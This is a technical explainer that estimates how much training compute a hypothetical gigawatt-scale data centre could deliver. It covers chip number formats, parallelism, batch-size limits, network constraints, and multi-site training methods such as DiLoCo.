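A GB200 does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 10 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers, so the imaginary site's peak is 1.15, 2.3 or 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Using fewer bits means more rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so 4-bit formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4 store a scale factor for each small block of numbers to reduce the rounding errors. The remaining errors can accumulate over a long run, especially if they are mostly in one direction when the software calculates how to adjust the parameters.

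Training in 8 bits is established enough that Nvidia's researchers use it as the standard for judging 4-bit training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in each format. The 4-bit model's error stayed close to the 8-bit model's, with a small gap late in training, and the two models did about equally well on test tasks.

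In the most careful comparison of 4-bit methods, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active, on up to a trillion tokens. With their best method, the error on the training text ended just under 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for the dense model and about 0.8% above it for the mixture-of-experts model. Even a 1% gap matters, because developers use a lot of compute to reduce this error by a few per cent.

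Those results depended on keeping the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the dense model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on. So a short trial can reveal that a method is unstable, but developers can't rely on short trials to choose a method for a run of many trillions of tokens.

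The layers left in 16 bits also limit the speed-up. If 15% of the arithmetic runs at the 16-bit rate and the other 85% runs four times as fast, the arithmetic as a whole runs about 2.8 times as fast. Work other than matrix multiplication reduces the speed-up further.

The largest 4-bit run with published details seems to be Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. That is 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, about a seventy-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic in most of the main layers. The run is evidence that the format works in a serious model, but Nvidia sells the hardware, and a run that occupied the imaginary site for months would be hundreds of times larger. For a run that large, 8-bit arithmetic is a reasonable assumption in 2026, and 4-bit is still risky.

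Training a given model takes the same number of FLOPs in any format, but a 4-bit run gets through them faster, possibly producing a slightly worse model. FLOP/s figures in different formats are therefore not directly comparable. A GB200 rack has a peak of 1,440 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in sparse 4-bit arithmetic and 180 × 10¹⁵ in dense 16-bit, so the same hardware can look eight times as powerful by the first figure as by the second. Its successor, the GB300, raises the dense 4-bit peak by half and leaves the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks unchanged.

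### Common errors

Many published estimates of a site's computing power are off by more than the difference between two generations of chips. Dividing a gigawatt of site power by the GB200's rated 1,200 W gives 833,000 chips, 1.8 times too many, because it leaves no power for the rest of the rack, the network or cooling. Treating site power as IT power overstates the number of chips by about 20% at a site like Meta's, and by more where cooling is less efficient. Using the sparse peak instead of the dense peak doubles the estimated computing power. Dividing by the rated wattage and multiplying by the sparse 16-bit peak gives 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the imaginary site, 3.6 times the correct figure.

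Readers can also use chips per gigawatt to check a company's announcement. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta expects its Prometheus cluster to reach roughly a million GPUs. At Meta's own rate of chips per gigawatt, a million GB200s would need about 2.2 GW, and newer chips draw more. The full version of the cluster, which Meta calls "gigawatt-scale", must therefore be well over twice the size of a 1 GW site.

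### What Vera Rubin should add

Nvidia's Vera Rubin began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of the new GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt. That number assumes an overhead of only 10% for cooling and losses, and the use of Nvidia's MaxLPS system, which moves unused power between racks much as Meta's software does. It comes from an illustrative scenario for inference (running finished models for users), and testing is still in progress.

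Training leaves less power to reallocate, because all the chips are busy at once. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips at 227 kW at the highest power setting. With 10% overhead, that is 3.5 kW per chip and about 290,000 chips per gigawatt, before counting the network between racks. A site that trains most of the time should fall between the two counts.

| Dense format | GB200 chip | 1 GW site, 460,000 GB200s | Rubin chip | 1 GW site, 290,000–400,000 Rubins |
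|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2–1.6 × 10²¹ |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.1–7.0 × 10²¹ |
| 4-bit | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 10–14 × 10²¹ |

The new chips deliver between 0 and 40% more peak computing per watt than GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 2.2 to 3 times as much in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. If a site's power supply can't grow, a developer who still trains in 16 bits would gain little by replacing its GB200s, while one who trains in 8 bits could more than double the site's peak.

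Nvidia also projects that Vera Rubin needs a quarter as many chips as the GB200 to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month. Higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 3.5 at most, so the rest of the fourfold reduction would have to come from faster memory and faster links between chips. If the projection holds, training per watt would rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, hasn't published a training run that confirms it.

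## Splitting one training run across hundreds of thousands of chips

Large runs use synchronous training, in which all the chips finish their parts of a step and combine the results before any chip starts the next step. The imaginary site's 460,000 chips would therefore spend part of each step waiting for data from one another. How long they wait depends on how the software divides the work.

A large model has to be split up because it doesn't fit on one chip. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for ordinary 32-bit training. The parameter and its gradient (how much the error changes when the parameter changes) take 4 bytes each, and the other 8 hold the running averages used by Adam, the usual method of turning gradients into updates. At that rate, a dense model with 5.8 trillion parameters, about the size the site could train in 100 days,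 needs 93 terabytes. A GB200 has 192 GB of memory, so one copy of the model takes up nearly 500 chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch of tokens | gradients | once per step | when a larger batch no longer saves steps |
| Tensor parallelism | the matrices inside a layer | partial results | several times per layer | where the fastest links end |
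| Pipeline parallelism | the stack of layers | the output of one group of layers | each time tokens move to the next group | when the batch has too few pieces to keep every group busy |
| Expert parallelism | the experts of an MoE model | each token's data, to its experts and back | at every MoE layer | when experts get too few tokens, or uneven numbers of them |

With data parallelism, several copies of the model process different tokens and then average their gradients, so that every copy makes the same update. Each chip receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, however many copies there are. That is a lot of data, but it moves only once per step. Most developers also use sharding, which spreads the gradients, Adam's averages or even the parameters across the copies instead of storing a full set on each. This saves memory but increases traffic between chips.

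Tensor parallelism needs much faster links. Each chip multiplies its own slice of a matrix, and the group has to add up the partial results before the next calculation can begin, so the chips can't easily do other work while they wait. Splitting more finely is also less efficient, because with four times as many chips in a group, each chip does a quarter as much arithmetic but still handles half as much traffic.

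Pipeline parallelism sends little data but leaves chips idle. The last group of layers, or stage, has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it, and the first stage has nothing to do while the last tokens finish. Software therefore cuts the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With P stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

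With 16 pipeline stages, chips are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% with 64. Newer schedules remove nearly all of this idle time by postponing the part of the backward pass that no other stage depends on, but they need at least 2P − 1 microbatches for P stages.

Expert parallelism depends on the experts getting similar numbers of tokens, because the other chips must wait for the chip whose expert gets the most tokens. Even when the load is balanced, each expert processes only a small part of the batch. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets about 3% of the tokens.

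*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that these four methods are the only ones available for the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. It also shows that a large cluster should use several at once. If network traffic were the only consideration, a dense run on 16 times as many chips should use four times as much tensor parallelism, twice as much data parallelism and twice as much pipeline parallelism.

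### What a 72-chip domain changes

NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joins eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 NVL72 system. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how a system far larger than the imaginary site, with 1.67 million GB200s, would train a dense model with about 100 trillion parameters in 4-bit arithmetic. Each layer is divided among 18 chips, so one 72-chip group holds the same layer for four copies of the model. Each of the model's 134 layers is a pipeline stage, and the full system holds 696 copies.

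The forward pass through a layer then takes 133 milliseconds of arithmetic. Tensor parallelism adds 8 milliseconds of transfers that the chips have to wait for, and handing the results to the next layer adds 2. Averaging the gradients takes much longer, but the chips can do most of it during the backward pass. Overall, the chips spend about 5% of each step waiting for the network.

The share of each step spent waiting rises to 20% for an MoE model with the same total number of parameters. That model does about a third of the arithmetic per token, but its copies still have to average the gradients of all the experts. If the links inside the domain were no faster than the ordinary network, the wait would take over 40% of the step for the dense model and 75% for the MoE model. Gherghescu and colleagues assume an ideal network, so real waits would be longer.

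The ordinary network between domains also matters. Nvidia's reference design gives each GB200 a 50 GB/s connection to it. Meta wanted 100 GB/s, which required one CPU (general-purpose processor) for every GPU instead of one for every two, and meant spreading each 72-chip domain over two racks. Ardestani and colleagues compared the two speeds in projections for a range of cluster sizes, and Meta chose the faster one because it expected the cluster to become part of a 1 GW system. Calculations by Gherghescu and colleagues suggest why this made sense for Meta. Going beyond 50 GB/s shortens the wait for their MoE model, the kind Meta was planning for, but not for their dense model.

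### Utilisation

A run's speed in tokens per second gives its utilisation:

**utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak FLOP/s)**

Model FLOPs utilization falls when chips wait for the network, pipeline stages sit idle, memory speed limits operations, or experts are unevenly loaded. Its numerator includes only the arithmetic the model itself requires, so calculations repeated to save memory are not counted.

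Developers of the largest recent models rarely publish the figure. Gherghescu and colleagues cite a range of 40% to 60% from work up to 2024 on training across many chips. The figure implied for Grok 4, roughly 56%, is near the top of that range. Plans for the imaginary site should assume the low end, because the site has more chips than any of those runs used, its chips run below their maximum power, and the model is likely to be an MoE.

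At 40% of its 16-bit peak of 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the site does 4.6 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, or 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days without breakdowns. A site with a full gigawatt of IT power and 550,000 chips would do about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Training in 8 bits should deliver more, but probably less than twice as much, because each step is shorter and waiting takes up a larger share of it.

### Why batches can't grow without limit

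Adding copies of the model is the simplest way to use more chips, and it would work indefinitely if the batch could grow with the cluster, but statistics limit the useful batch size. A batch is a sample of the training data, and its gradient is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives how much a training step improves the model as a function of how accurate that estimate is.

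The variance of the estimate falls in proportion to the size of the batch. In a small batch it is mostly noise, so doubling the batch allows a step about twice as useful, and the run needs half as many steps. In a very large batch there is hardly any noise left. Two such batches drawn at random would give almost the same gradient, so combining them costs twice the computing for almost no gain. If B is the batch size, McCandlish and colleagues find that

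progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

The noise scale is roughly the variance of the gradient between single examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When B equals the noise scale, a step makes half the maximum progress. The noise scale rises during training as the model improves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's intuition is that the closer a model's predictions are to the data, the more examples it takes to detect the remaining errors.

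Over a whole run, the critical batch size B_crit plays the same part:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch four times as large, it needs only 1.25 times the minimum steps but five times the minimum tokens. With a batch a quarter of the critical size, it needs five times the minimum steps but only 1.25 times the minimum tokens. Other researchers use "critical batch size" more strictly, to mean the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, so a planner has to check which definition a figure is based on.

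### Measurements since 2025

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) use the stricter definition in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of the OLMo language models saved at different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, looking for the largest batch that kept the error within 0.01 of the results for smaller ones. That batch size was near zero early in training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale underestimated the measured batch size by several orders of magnitude, perhaps because its derivation assumes a simpler method than Adam.

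A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training the 1-billion-parameter model, which cut the number of steps by 43% and slightly improved the final error.

How large a batch can be seems to depend mainly on the number of training tokens rather than on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds this from the steps needed to reach a given error, and *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the token count. The table extends several published rules to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 115 trillion tokens, the number given by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter for that much compute.

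| Basis | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|
| Plateau measured by Merrill and colleagues, not extrapolated | 17 million |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption, dense model | 20 million |
| The same, for a model with one eighth of its parameters active | 58 million |
| Fit to training tokens from a 302-million-parameter model, quoted in *Power Lines* | 93 million |
| DeepSeek's fit of the best batch size to compute, quoted in *Power Lines* | 310 million |

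The largest figure is eighteen times the smallest, and the extrapolations go far beyond the training runs they are based on. Two recent results support the higher estimates in the table. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, and the best error varied by no more than 0.004. The fit from the 302-million-parameter model puts the critical batch size for that run at 1.2 million tokens, so its estimates may be too low for newer training methods.

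Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia tested much larger batches, of up to 100 million tokens, in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). They compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with two newer methods, Muon and SOAP. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while the newer methods treat a whole matrix of parameters as a unit and take account of how its rows and columns vary together. AdamW got worse at the largest batches, but Muon and SOAP remained stable and kept learning efficiently from each token. The tests included MoE models with up to 72 billion parameters. In an MoE, large batches are more of a problem for the shared layers, which process every token, than for the experts, which each process only a few per cent of the batch.

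The newer methods, SOAP and Muon, have drawbacks. SOAP produced sudden jumps in the error at large batches until Khona and colleagues changed how it updates its record of past gradients. Both methods also need whole matrices at once, so the usual ways of sharding don't suit them. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon's token savings over Adam don't shrink as batches grow, which supports the case for using it.

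Results at Argonne National Laboratory are more mixed. Foreman reports that a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,391 steps, or about 50 million tokens per batch, so long runs can work with batches of that size. But in another 2-billion-parameter run, Muon broke down after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Argonne also has two unfinished runs of a 20-billion-parameter model that illustrate the waste an oversized batch causes. One reached an error of 2.44 after 6,010 steps with batches of about 100 million tokens. The other reached the same error after 6,301 steps with batches of about 25 million. The first run used nearly four times as many tokens but only about 5% fewer steps. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and both runs were at an early stage, when the critical batch size is still small.

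### One step at the imaginary site

A batch of 60 million tokens is a reasonable assumption for the imaginary site, provided the run starts with smaller batches. Divided equally, that is 130 tokens per chip per step with 460,000 chips, or 109 with 550,000. A chip can't do anything useful with so few tokens alone, so most chips have to work on the same tokens as many others.

Suppose the 72 chips of one domain share each layer, and 16 domains form a pipeline. One copy of the model then occupies 1,152 chips, and the site has room for 400 copies. Each copy processes 150,000 tokens per step, which can be split into 32 microbatches of about 4,700 tokens, just enough for a schedule with almost no idle time. If the model is dense and has 5.8 trillion parameters, its parameters, gradients and Adam averages take up 81 GB on each chip, well within the GB200's 192 GB.

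With eight-chip servers, a copy on 1,152 chips would need 144 pipeline stages and at least 287 microbatches of about 520 tokens each. In an MoE model that used 8 of 256 experts, each expert would process about 16 tokens at a time, compared with 150 in the 72-chip design. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, an H100 needs about 600 tokens at a time for arithmetic to take as long as reading and writing memory. Both designs would therefore lose speed on such a model, with a far greater loss in the eight-chip design.

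A run of 115 trillion tokens takes 1.9 million steps of 60 million tokens. To finish in 100 days, each step must take 4.5 seconds. In that time, each chip has to receive the averaged gradients for the 5 billion parameters it holds. At two bytes per number, that is about 20 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds at Meta's 100 GB/s and 0.4 seconds at 50 GB/s. For an MoE model with the same active parameters but four times the total, the transfer takes 0.8 or 1.6 seconds. The chips can do some of this during the backward pass, but a 1.6-second transfer would be hard to fit into a 4.5-second step without slowing it down.

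A smaller batch makes the problem worse, because the steps get shorter while the volume of gradients stays the same. With batches of 17 million tokens, the run needs 6.8 million steps of 1.3 seconds each. The 0.2-second transfer then takes up 16% of each step, up from 4%.

Gherghescu and colleagues don't account for the critical batch size in their design. Each of their 696 copies of the model processes pieces of 32,000 tokens and needs at least one piece in each of its 134 stages to keep every chip busy. This requires a batch of about 3 billion tokens, thirty times the largest that Khona and colleagues tested. The network may be fast enough, but a batch this large would probably waste most of the run's tokens.

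### The largest run a network can support

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month run can get before moving data becomes the main constraint. They built a simulator that tries every combination of the four kinds of parallelism on a simplified model and picks the fastest. They define the limit as the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

The bandwidth limit comes from geometry. Suppose a chip (or a server treated as one chip) holds a square slice of a matrix with d rows and d columns, and multiplies it by the data for b tokens. The arithmetic grows with d² × b, but the data it exchanges with its neighbours grows only with d × b. If d shrinks by half, there is a quarter of the arithmetic to do but still half of the data to move, so below some value of d the network is slower than the chip. There is also a smallest useful b, since the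 chip has to read its slice from memory for each group of tokens. Together, these two minimums determine how many chips can share one batch efficiently:

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size × arithmetic speed × training time / (layers × d² × b))²

With eight-chip H100 servers, a dense model with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the formula gives a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the full simulation. A company can exceed this limit by adding chips, but each chip then does less work. Utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do about four or five times as much work.

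Latency limits the size of a training run, however many chips it uses. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, with the message that follows it, takes about 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these operations in sequence for each training step, 200 forward and 200 back, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit at most about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Utilisation starts to fall in smaller runs, at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

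Faster hardware moves the limits, as the simulations for H100s show:

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in eight-chip servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same with one tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips joined at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed everywhere and one tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The 72-chip domain is a partial version of the third row. If a whole domain is treated as one server in the formula, with 100 GB/s per chip to the outside, the bandwidth limit rises about two-hundredfold, to roughly 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At 50 GB/s it rises only about thirteenfold, because the smallest useful d doubles and the limit falls with the fourth power of d. Both figures are rough. They are based on the assumption that the GB200's memory has kept pace with its arithmetic, and they don't account for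 delays inside the domain.

Larger batches could matter even more, since doubling the batch quadruples the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumes that the batch grows only with the sixth root of training compute. If it instead grows with about the cube root, as in DeepSeek's rule, the simulated limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They consider that rather optimistic. In 2024, they also doubted that methods such as Muon, which use more information about the shape of the error, would ever be practical in the largest runs. Khona and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption of slow batch growth is too pessimistic, though their models were far smaller than the imaginary site's.

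Other assumptions make the limits look higher than they are. The simulation assumes that chips never fail, that tokens spread evenly over the experts, and that each token goes to a single expert, though many current models use several. It also assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on more text, which takes more steps for the same compute and leaves less work to split among the chips in each step.

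The imaginary site's 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a fifth of even the H100 limit for dense models, and its 4.5-second steps are over a thousand times longer than the latency minimum. Five such sites working as one would reach the H100 limit. They would use 5 GW, which is within the range Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for the largest run of 2030, so 72-chip domains and larger batches will matter more for runs of that size than for a single gigawatt. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need 250 such sites for 100 days and would have cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024, so a company would run out of money long before it reached the latency limit.

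## Joining several sites into one training run

A 5 GW run would probably have to use several sites, because the largest one on Epoch AI's list of planned capacity should reach only about 2.3 GW of IT power by mid-2028. Smaller blocks of power are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* looks for American gas plants with unused capacity. The best location, a Maryland plant that generates only 2% of what it could in a year, has about 800 MW to spare. Utilities also tend to prefer smaller customers because, if an AI company goes bankrupt, its utility can find new buyers for a few hundred megawatts more easily than for five thousand.

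### What has to cross the gap

Developers who train across sites generally use data parallelism between them, with complete copies of the model at every site. The chips at each site add up their gradients locally, and the sites then exchange one set of totals per step. Tensor parallelism would need hundreds of exchanges per step, each delayed by the distance. With data parallelism, the link between two sites needs this much bandwidth in each direction:

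**bandwidth = parameters × bytes per parameter / time available for the exchange**

The time available is however long the chips can keep computing while the data travels, plus any delay the developer will accept.

Suppose a developer splits the imaginary site into two 500 MW sites, 1,000 km apart, and trains the dense model with 5.8 trillion parameters in steps of 4.5 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site sends 11.6 terabytes (93 terabits) of gradients per step. If the chips stop work during the exchange and the developer accepts a 5% delay, the exchange must finish in 0.225 seconds, which requires about 410 terabits per second (Tbps). If the software can overlap the exchange with half of the backward pass, the exchange can take 1.5 seconds and requires 62 Tbps. Overlapping it with the whole backward pass is unrealistic, because a layer's gradient isn't complete until the last microbatch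 has passed back through that layer.

An MoE model with four times as many total parameters needs four times the bandwidth, or about 1,650 Tbps in the more demanding case. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of optical fibres carries about 51 Tbps, so 33 pairs would be enough. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) explain in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that companies digging a trench on land often lay hundreds or thousands of pairs, because digging accounts for most of the cost.

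Distance itself adds little delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a round trip between the two sites takes 10 milliseconds. Even a round trip between the American coasts, which Patel and colleagues put at 43.2 milliseconds, is less than 1% of a 4.5-second step, and the sites exchange gradients only once per step. Patel and colleagues thought the coast-to-coast delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training, and it would be a real problem for a run with much shorter steps.

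### Epoch's 10 GW design

Epoch AI considers a much larger hypothetical case, in which 4,800 km of fibre joins 23 sites in the eastern United States in a ring. Each site is next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together, the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GB200s. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

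As a stress test, Epoch assumes that all of this compute goes into pretraining one MoE model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. A real developer would probably spend much of the compute on RL and on generating training data, which are easier to spread across sites.

With Epoch's batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. The gradients exchanged at each step total 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits), which a link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) carries in 190 milliseconds. A signal takes another 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, so the exchange lasts about 220 milliseconds, just under 5% of a step. Even if the chips sit idle during every exchange, the run takes at most five extra days.

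Epoch estimates that the network costs $410 million, including about $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings cost $90 billion and the computing racks another $150 billion. Epoch's itemised costs leave out transponders, which send and receive the light and which Patel and colleagues include among the basic equipment of any long-haul network. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion. The network would then cost nearly ten times as much, but still under 2% of the total.

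The batch size matters much more. Epoch extrapolates its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from measurements on far smaller runs, and it is eleven times the largest batch that Khona and colleagues tested. With batches of 100 million tokens, each step would have to take 0.43 seconds, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds would stretch the run from 100 days to about 150. Extra fibre couldn't bring the delay back under 5% of the step, or 22 milliseconds, because the signal's travel time alone is 24. The developer would have to do most of the exchange during computation, which Epoch's calculation doesn't require. A batch that small would also be a problem for a single 10 GW campus, since each chip would have only 27 tokens per step.

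Epoch also assumes that the developer can already coordinate the chips within each site, and that someone can get permits for thousands of kilometres of fibre across state lines. It doubts that these particular power plants would be available.

Epoch AI concludes that training across several sites is technically feasible, but that companies will prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, and it can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. For systems above 10 GW, Epoch expects companies to join sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The estimate supports that view, provided that training works with large batches.

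### What companies have built

Google has the longest public record of training across sites. Patel and colleagues report that it trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. They also describe a group of Google sites around Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, with another 50 miles away. Google's software kept the chips in step across campuses, as in ordinary synchronous training. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several buildings. Epoch AI suspects the buildings were close together and estimates that they drew only 20 to 200 MW in total.

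*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre and that the distances between them are not public. The longest published distance is 1,000 km, from an Nvidia test cited by Epoch AI in which a 340-billion-parameter model was trained across two data centres.

Microsoft is building a dedicated long-distance network to train models across several regions, and Epoch AI links this plan to Fairwater, the multi-gigawatt site in Wisconsin. *PowerScale* (Mehboob, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, which Microsoft calls an "AI superfactory", as data centres in different states that work as one cluster. Neither source names a model that Microsoft has trained this way.

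Meta joins the networks of separate buildings and regions with a layer of switches it calls backend aggregation, and gives the capacity between two regions as 16 to 48 Pbps. At 16 Pbps, the gradients of the 5.8-trillion-parameter model would cross in 6 milliseconds. Even 16 Pbps is nearly three times the 6 Pbps in Epoch's design, so Epoch's figure looks realistic for a company of Meta's size.

Meta's network is still much slower between buildings than inside them. The chips in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links to the aggregation layer can carry. This is tolerable if only gradients leave the building, but it would slow tensor or expert parallelism. The switches on long routes also need a lot of memory to hold data in transit when the far end is congested. Meta describes what the network can carry but doesn't give the distances or the results of a training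 run between regions.

### Synchronising less often

A company without petabit links can let its sites train separately for a while and combine the results occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All sites start from the same parameters, θ. Each site then takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, usually with AdamW. These are the inner updates, and they leave each site with slightly different parameters. The sites then exchange their changes and make one outer update:

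Δ = average over all sites of (θ − the site's new parameters)

next θ = θ − outer learning rate × (Δ combined with momentum)

Momentum carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the outer update averages the sites' models. Adding momentum gives a much better model.

The sites communicate only once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Kryś and colleagues report reductions of up to 500-fold. The basic method still sends the whole model at once, so the link is idle most of the time and then overloaded. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments, sends them at different steps, and continues training during the transfers.

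With 24 fragments and one sent per step, the two 500 MW sites would need about 0.9 Tbps in each direction for the dense model, compared with 62 to 410 Tbps for ordinary training. A single fibre pair could carry many times 0.9 Tbps. Compressing the changes from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the required bandwidth by another factor of four. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit compression did no noticeable harm but that 2-bit compression did.

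Their version also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, combines them and sends the result back. Douillard and colleagues tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, they did useful work 100% of the time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Having the program wait slightly longer, while the chips were still busy, raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully occupied.

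*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) takes another approach to the same problem, in which sites only partly mix their parameters, so their copies of the model never match exactly. The paper reports much less waiting on slow links and training progress close to DiLoCo's, for models of up to about a billion parameters.

### What it costs in quality

The sites' changes to the model point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. Douillard and colleagues find that with M sites, the average is about 1/√M as long as a typical site's change. With 16 sites, the model would move only a quarter as far per round unless the developer retuned the outer update. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately, which greatly improved results with 16 groups of chips and made less difference with eight. A developer with two or three large sites should have less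 trouble than one with dozens of small ones.

With this correction, eight groups did about as well as ordinary training. A dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 against 58.7 on image tasks. Douillard and colleagues report similar parity for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and MoE models of up to 3.8 billion active parameters, though on fewer tokens. The scores after post-training are less tidy:

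| How the 5-billion-parameter model was pretrained | Knowledge | Multilingual | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

Both DiLoCo models lost about three points on knowledge and gained on mathematics. But their mathematics scores differ by nearly seven points, so these tests are too noisy to show whether either method is slightly better.

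Other researchers have been less successful. Acker and colleagues used their own variant in 2025 and got worse results than ordinary training even before post-training, as Douillard and colleagues acknowledge. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) accepts that DiLoCo can match ordinary training for the same compute, but treats the loss from combining separately trained models as the method's central weakness. Kryś and colleagues note that startups using similar methods trained models of about 10 billion parameters over the internet, and that these scored below other models of their size. The startups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible, so the scores are weak evidence about what a large company could achieve.

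### Sites whose spare power varies

A site that shares its power supply with other work may have half its chips available one hour and all of them the next. Ordinary data parallelism can handle unequal sites by matching each one's share of the batch to its speed, but changing the shares or adding a site takes time. Douillard and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent groups of chips and up to twelve more that joined part of the time, as they might at night. Adding all twelve cut training time by 38% with DiLoCo and 20% with ordinary training, for the same total compute and nearly the same test scores.

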